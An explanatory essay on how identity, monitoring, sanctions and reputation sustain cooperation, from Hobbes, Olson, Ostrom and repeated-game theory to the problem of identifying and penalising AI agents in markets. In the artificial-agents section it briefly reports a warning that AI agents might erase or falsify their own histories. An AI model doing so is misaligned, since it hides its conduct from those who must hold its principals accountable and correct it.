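# Institutions and cooperation: how identity and sanctions stop defection among people, and what carries over to artificial agents

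## Why agents defect, and what identity and sanctions are meant to change

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if all do so. Fishing crews that empty a shared bay are in one, and so are two traders who could each take the other's goods without sending their own. Acting selfishly in such a situation is called defection, and its opposite is cooperation. Economists and political theorists have long argued that people escape social dilemmas through institutions, which make agents recognisable to each other and penalise defection. Developers now build software that can buy, bargain and write code on someone's behalf, so artificial agents face the same problem.

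### Two games and a pasture

The standard model of defection is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a plainer version. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each decides whether to hand over the cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both hand over their caps, each ends up with 2, and if both keep them, each has 1. If only one hands over a cap, the keeper has both, worth 3, and the giver has nothing. In the table, Bill's payoff comes first.

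| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If she keeps, he gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. He does better by keeping in both cases, so he does not need to guess what Rose will do or know how she values the caps. Rose can reason the same way, and they each end up with 1 when they could have had 2. A promise beforehand does not help because it does not change the payoffs.

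Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium when no single agent gains by departing from it alone. Mutual keeping is the only equilibrium here: from the exchange, either player can move from 2 to 3 by holding on to the cap. The word carries no approval. It marks where behaviour tends to stay, and in a social dilemma it stays somewhere bad. (Repeated play can change this, since a player can answer a defection in a later round.)

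Larger groups face the same problem over public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens per round. Participants could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. Each contributed token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 tokens poorer.

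| The other three members | You contribute 20 | You keep 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32 | 44 |
| All keep 20 | 8 | 20 |

Keeping everything earns 12 tokens more in either row. If all four reason this way they earn 20 each, against the 32 that full contribution would have brought. This is free-riding, which is defection on a shared effort or good. Size can make it worse. If the 1.6 tokens had to go round forty people, each would receive 0.04, and someone who contributed 20 would lose 19.2 by it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dissent from Brennan and Brooks, who argue that in more realistic cases the temptation depends on how many others cooperate and not on the size of the group.)

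People initially contribute more than the theory predicts. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60% of the endowment. By the last round, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. They interpret this to mean that many people will cooperate if others do but hate contributing while others free ride, so a few selfish members can lead the rest to stop contributing, even when most of the group is not selfish.

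A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, is one from which it is hard to exclude users and where one user's take leaves less for others. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons, using the example of herdsmen on an open pasture. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra cow brings its owner 10 but does 20 worth of damage to the grass. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, so he comes out 8 ahead by adding the cow. When all ten do so, each gains 10 and loses 20. Common pools suffer because people take too much, whereas public goods suffer because people give too little. But the best level of use is not zero. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's model, the total benefit peaks well short of complete abstention, and the temptation to graze grows as others hold back, since the grass they spare goes to whoever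 uses it. A rule for a commons must therefore set how much people may take, and somebody has to measure what they take.

### Rules of the game, or an equilibrium of a larger one

Scholars use the word "institution" in two ways. The economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as the rules of the game in a society, from constitutions and contracts down to customs and taboos. On this view, people add institutions to an existing game. Suppose a court imposes a 2-unit fine on anyone who keeps a cap. Keeping now earns 1 against a giver and −1 against a keeper. Giving still earns 2 and 0, so both players do best by giving. But this assumes that the court always collects the fine. In *The Rules of the Game*, Shepsle (2016), who once worked with North's definition himself, notes that it explains little about where rules come from or why they last, and that it makes no provision for people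 breaking them.

The other meaning treats the institution as an equilibrium of a larger game, in which judges, police officers and legislators are also players with their own motives. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, give the example of driving. Americans keep to the right mainly because they expect others to do so and want to avoid accidents, although the law also requires it. On Massachusetts highways, the legal limit is 65 miles per hour, but the police sometimes stop cars at 85 and never at 68. A driver who wants to know the effective limit has to predict what the police will do, and the statute is only a rough guide to that. Under this meaning, an account of the caps also has to explain why the court would collect its fine.

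Some writers want to keep both meanings. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, define institutions as rules in equilibrium, which people have an incentive to follow given that others follow them. They add that an equilibrium alone is not enough, since mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium, yet nobody would call it an institution, because each player can arrive at it without considering the other. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, replies that defining institutions is a different task from analysing how they work. That seems fair, and a workable definition can draw on both sides by treating an institution as a lasting set of rules, together with the expectations and enforcement that make agents follow them. The starting point still matters in practice, because an author who begins with rules may assume the enforcement that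 an author who begins with equilibria has to explain.

### When a sanction deters

A sanction is a cost that others impose on an agent because it broke a rule. It may be a rebuke, a fine or exclusion from the group. Let *g* be the gain from defecting, *F* the size of the penalty, and *p* the chance that a defection actually brings the penalty. An agent who cooperates receives some amount *A*. An agent who defects receives *A* + *g* and loses *F* with probability *p*, so the expected payoff is *A* + *g* − *pF*. Defecting does not pay when *A* ≥ *A* + *g* − *pF*, which reduces to

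*pF* ≥ *g*.

The condition assumes an agent who treats a 50% chance of losing 10 as equal to a certain loss of 5, and who roughly knows both *p* and *F*. It also assumes that nobody punishes cooperators. If cooperators suffer the same penalty with probability *q*, cooperating is worth only *A* − *qF*. The condition then becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *g*, because the penalty deters defection only to the extent that defecting makes the penalty more likely.

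Monitoring means finding out who did what, so that sanctions fall on the right agent. Identity is whatever lets others connect an agent's present conduct to its past and future conduct. Suppose the four players can see only the total in the project, one of them is already free-riding, and the group responds by fining a member at random. Each player then has a one-in-four chance of being fined whether or not they contribute, so *p* and *q* are equal and no fine, however large, deters free-riding.

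Fehr and Gächter separated monitoring from identity. When participants could punish, each saw what every other group member had just contributed, so they could penalize whoever had held back in that round. But in the groups that stayed together, the computer shuffled the order of the other three members on the screen every round, so nobody could tell whether the member who gave nothing in round four was the one who gave nothing in round three. Without an identity that lasted across rounds, members could not build a reputation, which is what others know or believe about an identity's past conduct.

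In that game, the gain from free-riding, *g*, is 12 tokens. If the group notices a missing contribution 80% of the time, traces it to the right member in half of those cases, and carries out the penalty in three-quarters of the traced cases, then *p* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3, and the penalty must be at least 12 / 0.3 = 40 tokens. The group can take that much, because a free-rider among three contributors has earned 44. But if members can change their names between the act and the fine, so that tracing succeeds only a quarter of the time, *p* falls to 0.15 and the necessary fine rises to 80 tokens, more than the free-rider has. Fehr and Gächter's rules set the same limit, since punishment could not reduce a participant's earnings from the project stage below zero.

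So *p* depends on identity and monitoring, and *F* depends on what the agent has to lose, which may be money, a licence, a place in the group or, among agents who will meet again, the others' future cooperation. Better detection can replace a heavier penalty only up to a point, because *p* cannot exceed 1. Even if every defection is detected, *F* must be at least as large as *g*. This mechanism cannot deter an agent that owns nothing and expects nothing from the people it cheats.

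### Who pays for the punishment

The example assumed that somebody carries out the penalty. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment the participants did this themselves, which is known as peer punishment. After seeing the contributions, each member could assign points to the others. Each point cut the target's earnings from the project stage by 10%. Assigning one point cost the punisher one token, and assigning three cost four. It would take three points to make a free-rider with 44 tokens regret his choice, leaving him with 30.8 tokens instead of the 32 he could have had by contributing. The three contributors could assign one point each, which would cost them one token apiece.

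Punishing the free-rider is cheap, but no member gets back the token spent on it, and the round's contributions have already been made. In the sessions that reshuffled the groups every round, any lesson the free-rider learned would mostly benefit strangers. A member who cares only about money therefore assigns no points and hopes that the others will. The free-rider can predict this, so the threat does not worry him, and he keeps his 20 tokens. Fehr and Gächter point out that, on the standard assumption that players are rational and selfish, the power to punish should not change what anyone contributes.

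Someone who cooperates but leaves the punishment of defectors to others is a second-order free-rider. Punishment protects everyone but burdens only the punisher, so it is itself a public good, and people are tempted to free-ride on it too. Any claim that sanctions solve social dilemmas must therefore explain why anyone contributes to them. A police force does not remove this problem, because the members must fund it and the officers need a reason to act. Greif and Kingston criticize work that starts from rules for treating enforcement as a cost without examining the monitors' incentives.

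### Artificial agents

An artificial agent is a software system that chooses actions towards a goal. Reinforcement-learning agents adjust their behaviour over many trials to collect more of a numerical reward that their designers specify. Other agents run on large language models, which learn to predict text. Developers connect these models to tools such as a web browser or a payment account and instruct them in ordinary language. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of telling an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

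None of the terms in *pF* ≥ *g* carries over to artificial agents automatically. The gain and the penalty must be measured in terms of whatever the agent pursues, and Hadfield and Koh stress that designers cannot be sure what that is, because the reward they specify is as incomplete as any contract. A fine may also fall on the principal without changing the agent's conduct. The probability *p* depends on identifying the agent and knowing what it did. A firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued, but Hadfield and Koh found no comparable system of identity and registration for AI agents at the end of 2025. They also warn that without robust record-keeping, agents might erase or falsify their own histories. Unlike people, two programs may be able to read each other's source code before they move, and Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium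 of a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

The main positions differ over who or what should supply the missing incentive to cooperate. The tradition of Thomas Hobbes relies on an outside enforcer with the power to compel. Others expect reputation to suffice, since agents who know a cheat's record can refuse to deal with him. Elinor Ostrom found many communities that look after their own fisheries, forests and pastures, chiefly small groups whose members have similar interests and expect to stay. Some argue that law matters most as a way for ordinary people to agree on what they will punish together. For artificial agents, some propose building cooperation in from the start and doing without institutions. Much of the disagreement is about whether punishment does enough good to justify the losses it causes, whether artificial agents respond to it, whether anyone can give them lasting identities,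 what they have that a penalty could take away, and who controls the punishers.

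## The case for an outside enforcer

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that promises hold only where a power above the parties can punish whoever breaks them. Mancur Olson and Garrett Hardin reached similar conclusions in the 1960s, Olson from the economics of groups and Hardin from the overuse of shared resources.

### Covenants without the sword

Hobbes begins with people who have no government. He considers them roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a trick or with a few allies. They fight over goods and reputation, and also out of distrust (he calls it "diffidence"), since anyone who fears an attack has reason to strike first. Hobbes calls this condition war even on days when nobody fights, because everyone knows that fighting may start. Few people in this condition will plant a field, because a stranger may take the crop.

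They could agree to stop, but Hobbes thinks the agreement would fail because whoever carries out his part first "does but betray himself to his enemy." Suppose one farmer helps a neighbour with the harvest this week in return for help next week. Once the neighbour's crop is in, he has nothing more to gain by returning the help. The first farmer expects this, so he doesn't help in the first place.

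Hobbes then considers what might make the neighbour keep his word. Pride in keeping promises would do it, but he thinks it is too rare to rely on. Two people without a government can make each other swear by the God they fear, but Hobbes thinks most people fear other people more. That leaves human punishment, which must be "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach of their covenant." This is the condition *pF* ≥ *g* when punishment is certain. Once a power can compel both farmers, Hobbes says the first must do his part, because he no longer has a good reason to hold back.

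Hobbes also explains why people cannot secure themselves by banding together without a ruler. A small alliance is insecure, because a few more men on the other side can decide the fight. A large crowd without a leader disagrees about how to use its strength, and people who unite against an enemy fall out after the victory. He admits that bees and ants live together without government, but says that their private good is the same as their common good. He concludes that people must authorise one person or assembly to act for them all, each on condition that the others do so too.

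The agreement that creates the sovereign is itself a promise, and people make it before anyone can enforce it. Whoever disarms first takes the same risk as the farmer who harvests first. Hobbes allows that a sovereign may also come to power by conquest, and he counts promises made out of fear as binding, so he can explain how some governments begin. But he still has to explain who disarms first when a government is founded by agreement.

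### The reply to the Foole

Hobbes imagines an opponent, the Foole, who holds that breaking a promise is reasonable whenever one gains by it. Hobbes's answer covers only cases in which the other party has already done its part, or in which some power can enforce the promise. In the first kind of case, for example, a captor frees a prisoner of war who has promised a ransom. Hobbes thinks the prisoner must pay, even without a court to make him.

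He gives two reasons why breaking such promises is unwise. First, we should judge an action by what the person could foresee, so a cheat who gets away with it was lucky but still chose badly. Second, nobody survives a state of war without allies. A group that accepts a man who cheats his helpers does so by mistake, and he cannot count on such mistakes. If the group finds him out and expels him, he will probably die.

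The penalty in this argument is so large that even a small chance of detection deters cheating. If someone gains 10 by cheating and loses 1,000 if expelled, any chance of detection above 1% is enough. But the allies impose this penalty themselves, without a sovereign, so Hobbes has in effect conceded that reputation can sometimes keep people honest. His case for a sovereign is stronger where the threat of expulsion is weak, as in a port full of strangers, where a cheat's next partner has never heard of him and he can join another group if expelled from one.

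### Large groups and shared resources

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people in large groups will not act on a common interest, even if they are rational and all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Suppose a union campaigns for a pay rise worth $500 to each of 10,000 workers, who will all get it if the campaign succeeds, whether or not they paid dues. If one worker's dues of $50 raise the chance of success by one in ten thousand, they add $500 to the workers' combined expected gain but only five cents to his own.

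Olson concludes that a large group needs either coercion or a separate incentive only for members who contribute. The union might win a rule requiring everyone in the workplace to join, or it might offer members cheap insurance. He thinks a union usually needs some form of compulsory membership to survive. He also suggests that large lobbies get their members and power mainly from their other activities, and that the lobbying is a by-product.

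In a small group, by contrast, a member with a large enough stake may provide some of the common good alone. The group will usually still end up with too little of it, and Olson observes that members with small stakes tend to exploit those with large ones. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, points out that Olson left open whether groups of intermediate size would provide the good. Because he defined these groups by how noticeable each member's actions are, his theory is partly about monitoring.

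Later scholars called Olson's claim the "zero contribution thesis". The results of the public goods experiments that Fehr and Gächter describe fit it badly in the early rounds and much better in the last. Even if Olson is right, his argument supports a weaker conclusion than Hobbes's. Each member needs an individual incentive to contribute, but that incentive could be a benefit such as an insurance policy, and if it is coercion, a body smaller than a state could apply it.

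*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) argues for coercion. Hardin compares the herdsman on an open pasture to a bank robber, who treats the bank as a commons, and thinks it is equally useless to rely on either one's sense of responsibility. Appeals to conscience restrain only people who have a conscience, which leaves more for those who don't. He therefore recommends "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected." His model is taxes, which people grumble about but support because they know what would happen if paying were voluntary.

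This partly answers the worry that coercion is simply oppression, since a herdsman can sensibly vote for a limit that he would break if it were voluntary. But a majority can bind people who never agreed. Hardin's main concern was population growth, and he wanted to end the right of families to decide how many children to have. Ten years later, in 1978, he put less emphasis on consent. Ostrom quotes him as writing that people in a crowded world must answer to a coercive force outside themselves, which he called Leviathan, after Hobbes.

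### An authority that makes mistakes

Ostrom tests the argument for central control with a model of two herders who share a meadow. The meadow can feed a fixed number of animals for a season. A herder who cooperates grazes half that number, and one who defects grazes as many as he can sell at a profit. She then adds a government agency that fines defectors 2 units.

| | No agency | Agency always right | Agency right 70% of the time |
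|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 each | 10 each | 9.4 each |
| One defects | 11 for the defector, −1 for the other | 9 for the defector, −1 for the other | 9.6 for the defector, −1.6 for the other |
| Both defect | 0 each | −2 each | −1.4 each |

Without the agency, defecting earns a herder 1 unit more whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with nothing. If the agency is always right, cooperating earns 1 unit more than defecting. A herder gets 10 rather than 9 if the other cooperates, and −1 rather than −2 if the other defects. Both herders therefore cooperate, earn 10 each and pay no fine.

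Now suppose the agency sometimes gets it wrong. It fines a defector with probability *y* and a cooperator with probability *x*. The gain from defecting is 1 and the fine is 2, so the condition (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *g* becomes

(*y* − *x*) × 2 ≥ 1, or *y* − *x* ≥ 0.5.

Ostrom assumes that the agency judges defectors and cooperators with equal accuracy, so that *x* = 1 − *y*. Substituting gives 2*y* − 1 ≥ 0.5, or *y* ≥ 0.75. At exactly 0.75 the herders are indifferent, so Ostrom requires an accuracy greater than 0.75.

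If the agency is right only 70% of the time, both herders still defect. Each pays the fine of 2 with probability 0.7, so they average −1.4 each, compared with 0 without the agency. At 74% accuracy they do slightly worse, averaging −1.48, because they still defect and pay more fines. Just above 75%, they switch to cooperating and average about 9.5 each.

The force of this objection to an enforcer depends partly on the fine, which Ostrom set at only 2. If the agency doubles it to 4, the condition becomes (2*y* − 1) × 4 ≥ 1, and an accuracy of 62.5% is enough. An agency that is right 70% of the time then succeeds, and each herder earns 8.8 on average after mistaken fines. The agency could also require better proof. If it never fined a cooperator, it could keep the fine at 2 and would need to catch only half of the defectors.

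The model also omits the agency's cost and assumes that officials know how many animals the meadow can feed. Ostrom doubts that officials often know this, whereas herders who use the same meadow every year have a fairly good idea. She also thinks mistaken sanctions are more common than advocates of central control suppose. She cites governments that took over village forests but hired too few foresters and paid them so little that bribes became a normal part of their income.

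### The defenders' reply

A defender of the outside enforcer can accept all this and reply that a badly informed authority needs better information. Ostrom's own alternative still includes an enforcer. The herders negotiate a contract that both must accept, and they pay someone to enforce it. They will cooperate as long as each herder's share of the fee is less than 10, the amount each gains by escaping mutual defection. The herders write the rules themselves and have reason to report each other's violations, so they may not need to hire monitors. But the model assumes that the enforcer always does what they paid for, and Ostrom acknowledges that a real one might not.

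The need for a state is clearest when the parties are strangers, can easily leave and have a lot to gain by cheating. Suppose a buyer can disappear with goods worth $10,000, while future business with the seller and everyone the seller might warn is worth $500 to him. The threat of losing that business will not deter him. Ostrom herself says groups may fail when their members cannot communicate, have no way to build trust or do not expect to share a future, and that such groups may need outside help. She adds that no market can last long without public institutions to support it.

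She also gives examples of private enforcement. Businesses often take disputes to an arbitrator instead of a civil court, and professional sports leagues employ their own monitors. Defenders of an outside enforcer can answer that firms which choose an arbitrator already know whom they are dealing with, and that a court will usually enforce the award if the loser refuses to pay. A league's threat to expel a club works because the club has few other places to play. On this view, nothing smaller than a state has made large numbers of strangers keep their promises when they can walk away.

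That is a claim about history, and Hobbes, Olson and Hardin do not establish it, because they argue mostly from assumptions about what people want. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), a review of three decades of research, notes that the tragedy follows only under certain assumptions about motives, the rules of use and the resource itself. Hobbes himself describes kings, who have no power above them, as gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. Yet he admits that their subjects do not suffer the misery of people without a government, because the kings protect their subjects' industry. So the lack of a common enforcer is not always ruinous, although the forts, garrisons and spies he mentions are an expensive substitute. The defenders' case is more convincing for markets full of strangers than for cooperation in general.

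### Someone to hold responsible

Artificial agents could easily create markets of this kind. An agent might order stock from a supplier it has never dealt with, and a supplier that ships before payment is like Hobbes's first performer. If the money never comes, the supplier needs someone to sue, most naturally the user who instructed the agent. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) asks how the supplier would identify that user. In mid-2025, agents such as OpenAI's Operator still needed users to enter their own names and card details for each purchase. AI companies intend to remove the user from most of these steps.

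Courts have the same problem, because they can hear a claim only against a defendant over whom they have jurisdiction, and for an individual this often depends on a registered home address. Companies must give the state a name and address for legal papers, so a creditor does not have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield wants a comparable public register for agents. She accepts that private schemes are possible, but they can bind only the parties to a transaction and the scheme's own members. For example, an online marketplace could expel an agent that cheated one of its sellers, but expulsion would not compensate an outside inventor whose patent the agent had infringed.

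The enforcer view can hold even if the agent itself does not fear punishment, because a user or developer who expects to pay for what an agent does has a reason to choose it carefully and limit what it may do. But the state must be able to find that person and take enough from them. If it traces the user of a cheating agent in only one case in five, deterring a $10,000 theft takes a penalty of at least $50,000. If the user acts through a company whose only asset is $20,000, and the court can reach nothing else, that penalty will not deter the theft.

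## The case for reputation without an enforcer

Agents who expect to deal with each other again can punish a cheat without a court, by refusing to cooperate the next time. Hobbes relied on this when he replied to the Foole that a man who cheats his allies will lose them. Game theorists have since worked out how much future business agents must expect for this threat to work, and how much others must know about the cheat. Historians disagree about whether medieval merchants relied on this threat when they traded.

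### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose Bill and Rose now meet every week, each time with new caps and the same preferences. After each exchange, the chance that they meet again is δ, the continuation probability. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each gives until the other keeps a cap, and from then on always keeps.

If Bill goes on giving, he gets 2 in every round, and his expected total is 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). If he keeps his cap this week, he gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Giving is at least as good when

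2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

At δ = 0.9 they can expect nine more rounds, and Bill makes 20 by giving and 12 by keeping, so he gives. At δ = 0.3 he makes about 2.9 by giving and 3.4 by keeping, so he keeps. Keeping gains him 1 now and loses him 1 in each later round, so he has reason to give only if he expects at least one more round. This is the condition *pF* ≥ *g* with lost business as the penalty.

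Rose's threat is credible because she loses nothing by carrying it out. Once she expects Bill to keep his caps, she gets 1 by keeping hers and 0 by giving. So two players who meet repeatedly have no problem of second-order free-riding. In Fehr and Gächter's four-player project, a free-rider would earn 44 tokens once and 20 in each later round, instead of 32 throughout, so the threshold is again (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 1/2. But the threat is cruder in a larger group like this, because the other three can carry it out only by withholding their own contributions, and then they lose what they were earning from each other.

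The threat also works only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If Bill and Rose know that the tenth week is the last, both will keep in that week. Cooperating in the ninth week can't change that, so both will keep then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. For this reason, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on a game with the same payoffs as the caps, uses a biased coin to decide whether each game continues.

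Cooperation under grim trigger is one case of a general result, the folk theorem. If the continuation probability is close enough to 1, any outcome that gives every player more than they could secure alone can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Milgrom, North and Weingast note in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990) that this holds for virtually all repeated games, whatever the number of players or the size of the payoffs.

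The theorem's weakness is that it allows too many outcomes. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium, since neither player gains by being the only one to give. Unfair bargains can be equilibria too. Suppose Rose keeps her cap every third week while Bill gives every time, and both will keep forever if the other breaks the pattern. Bill averages about 1.3 a round and Rose about 2.3. At δ = 0.9 Bill still does better by accepting this than by breaking the pattern, which would leave him with 1 a round from then on. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but something else must explain why people cooperate and on what terms.

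Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The winner, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. It won again in a second tournament against 62 entries, whose designers knew the first result. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it won overall because it drew many opponents into cooperating. The ranking depended on which other programs took part, however, and tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. If two tit-for-tat programs are playing and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident happens.

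### Changing partners

Most traders deal with many people, so a trader who cheats one person may deal with someone else next. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation among language models fell sharply when they played repeated games with changing partners. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when partners change and each member knows only what has happened to him.

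The method is contagion, in which everyone cooperates until someone cheats them, and from then on they defect against everybody. Suppose ten people pair off at random each week without recognising each other, and Anna cheats Ben. The following week both defect, and they turn two more people into defectors unless they happen to meet each other, which has a one in nine chance. Others soon defect against Anna, who would have done better to cooperate with Ben.

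In a large community, the consequences of Anna's cheating come back to her slowly. The number of defectors can at most double each week, so in a town of 1,024 traders the breakdown takes at least ten weeks to reach everyone, and Anna can cheat honest partners in the meantime. Ben also needs a reason to start defecting, because by continuing to cooperate he might keep the town honest a little longer and profit from that himself. Kandori's construction solves this second problem only if a cooperator loses enough when meeting a defector that Ben would rather defect.

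Glenn Ellison removed that restriction in 1994, as described in the Northwestern University slides *Lecture 16* (2023). He first let everyone see the same random number at the end of each round. If the number is high enough, everyone forgives and starts again. The right chance of forgiveness makes the punishment severe enough to deter Anna but mild enough that Ben will join in. Ellison then showed that sufficiently patient players do not need the random number, and that his equilibria survive occasional mistakes.

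This last step answers an objection that Milgrom and colleagues report from Kandori's own earlier work, that such a system is "brittle" and small disturbances can destroy honest trade. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* points out that many later models omit mistakes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, associate contagion with large groups, whose members know little about each other's past, and exclusion with small groups, whose members can observe each other accurately. Even so, contagion is hard to accept as a description of a working market, because it punishes honest traders along with the cheat, and a single bad sale could halt a whole town's trade for a time.

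In Kandori's second result, traders have more information about each other, because each carries a visible label that changes by fixed rules after every meeting. With these labels, the folk theorem holds again even though partners change. Milgrom and colleagues describe a simple rule of this type. A trader is in good standing if he did what the rule required at his last meeting. Traders in good standing give to each other but not to anyone in bad standing. A trader in bad standing must give to whomever he meets, which restores his good standing.

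With the caps, a cheat gains 1 today. At his next meeting he gives while his partner keeps, so he gets 0 instead of 2. The rule deters him if 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as when Bill and Rose met every week. If he keeps at that meeting to avoid the punishment, he gains 1 but stays in bad standing and loses another 2 next time. The partner who punishes him gets 3 instead of 2, and would lose his own standing if he let the cheat off. So changing partners need not weaken the threat if the labels are accurate and nobody can escape a bad one by taking a new name.

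### Helping people who have helped others

Biologists reached a similar idea through indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who are known to have helped others. In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund asked how much people must know about each other for it to work. Suppose that helping costs the helper *c* and gives the other person *b*. Everyone helps unless they know that the other has refused to help in the past, and they know this with probability *q*. Someone who always helps, and gets help in return, makes *b* − *c*. Someone who never helps pays nothing and receives *b* only from people who don't know his record, or (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helping is the better course when

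*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, or *q* > *c*/*b*.

Someone who gives a cap loses 1 and the recipient gains 2, so more than half of all partners must know a person's record for cooperation to last. If the recipient gained ten times what the giver lost, just over 10% would be enough. Gossip can therefore fail to reach most people and still sustain favours that help the recipient much more than they burden the giver, such as giving directions or lending a tool.

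The derivation does not cover people who refuse for good reason. Suppose Anna refuses to help Carl because Carl never helps anyone. An observer who judges by the last act alone sees that Anna refused someone, and refuses to help her. Anna would have done better to help Carl and keep a clean record. But if most people do that, Carl gets help too and has no reason to change. Judging by the last act thus encourages second-order free-riding.

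In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for rules that avoid the problem. In their model, observers judge a person by what that person did, the person's own standing, and the standing of whoever needed help. Each of these has two possibilities, so observers must judge eight situations as good or bad. A person deciding whether to help faces four situations, depending on the two parties' standings. This makes 2⁸ × 2⁴ = 4,096 combinations of judgements and behaviour, and eight of them kept cooperation high and defectors out. Under all eight, people gain or keep good standing by helping someone in good standing, and lose it by refusing such a person. A person in good standing can refuse someone in bad standing and still keep their good standing.

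Observers then have to remember more history. To judge Anna, an observer has to know about Carl, and to judge Carl, the observer has to know whom Carl refused. Tewolde and colleagues report that scholars have not agreed on how much of this history a reputation system should include, and that simpler rules seem to fit human behaviour better.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa also assumed that everyone agrees about each person's standing. Suppose instead that Dora wrongly believes Carl to be in good standing. When Anna refuses Carl, the others approve, but Dora, applying the same rule, marks Anna down. Dora then refuses Anna, as the rule requires, and the others, who still think well of Anna, mark Dora down. Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied such private mistakes in 2018 and found that most of the eight rules were no longer stable. Even where one of them took hold, frequent mistakes could reduce cooperation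 considerably.

### A judge without police

Such disagreements matter less if everyone consults the same record. Milgrom and colleagues built a model around a keeper of such a record, with the Champagne fairs of twelfth- and thirteenth-century France in mind. Merchants came to these fairs from far away, often with samples, and promised to deliver the rest of the goods later. If a merchant broke his promise after going home, the judges at the fair could not seize his goods. The model is named after the law merchant, a commercial code. By their account, private judges drawn from the merchants applied this code across Europe.

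No two traders in the model ever meet twice, and each knows only his own past dealings. Left to themselves, they all cheat. The authors then add a judge who keeps records but cannot force anyone to pay. Each trade has five steps:

1. Before trading, each party may pay the judge a fee *Q* to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim who paid the fee may appeal, at a cost *C*. The judge always discovers the truth.
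4. The judge orders the cheat to pay damages *J*. Paying them costs the cheat *f*(*J*), which may be more than *J* because assets can lose value when they change hands.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge keeps a permanent record of any refusal.

Nobody trades honestly with a person who has an unpaid judgment or who skipped the fee. If honest trade earns 1 and cheating an honest partner earns α, the system holds together when

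(1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and *f*(*C*).

A judge who relies on voluntary payment has to keep the penalty within limits. It must be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating, and the damages must make an appeal worthwhile. But if the penalty exceeds the value of the cheat's future trade, he will leave without paying.

The paper's most demanding example still works. An honest trade earns $100 and cheating earns $700. The fee is $33, an appeal costs $300, and half of any payment is lost on the way. At δ = 0.9, a trader can expect nine more trades worth $67 each after the fee, or $603 in total. The judge awards the victim $300, which costs the cheat $600 to pay. That cancels the extra $600 he made by cheating, but he would still rather pay it than lose $603 in future trade. The victim recovers the cost of the appeal but nothing for the loss itself.

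The fee also keeps traders from leaving the checking to others, because it buys a trader both information about his partner and the right to appeal. If he doesn't pay it, his partner cheats him, knowing he cannot appeal. When the system works, nobody cheats, so the traders pay nothing for appeals or damages, only the fee on each trade.

A judge can also abuse the records. Milgrom and colleagues consider one who threatens to invent an unpaid judgment against a trader unless the trader bribes him. In their solution, traders refuse because they expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand forever. A trader who refuses misses one trade, and the judge loses his fee. But traders must be more patient for this to work than for ordinary cheating to be deterred. In the $700 example, refusing is worth about $600, while a trader who pays the bribe, cheats his partner and never comes back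 makes $667 less the bribe, so he would pay a $50 bribe. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.91 is enough to make him refuse. Milgrom and colleagues leave open a case they regard as harder, in which a trader with a real unpaid judgment bribes the judge to hide it.

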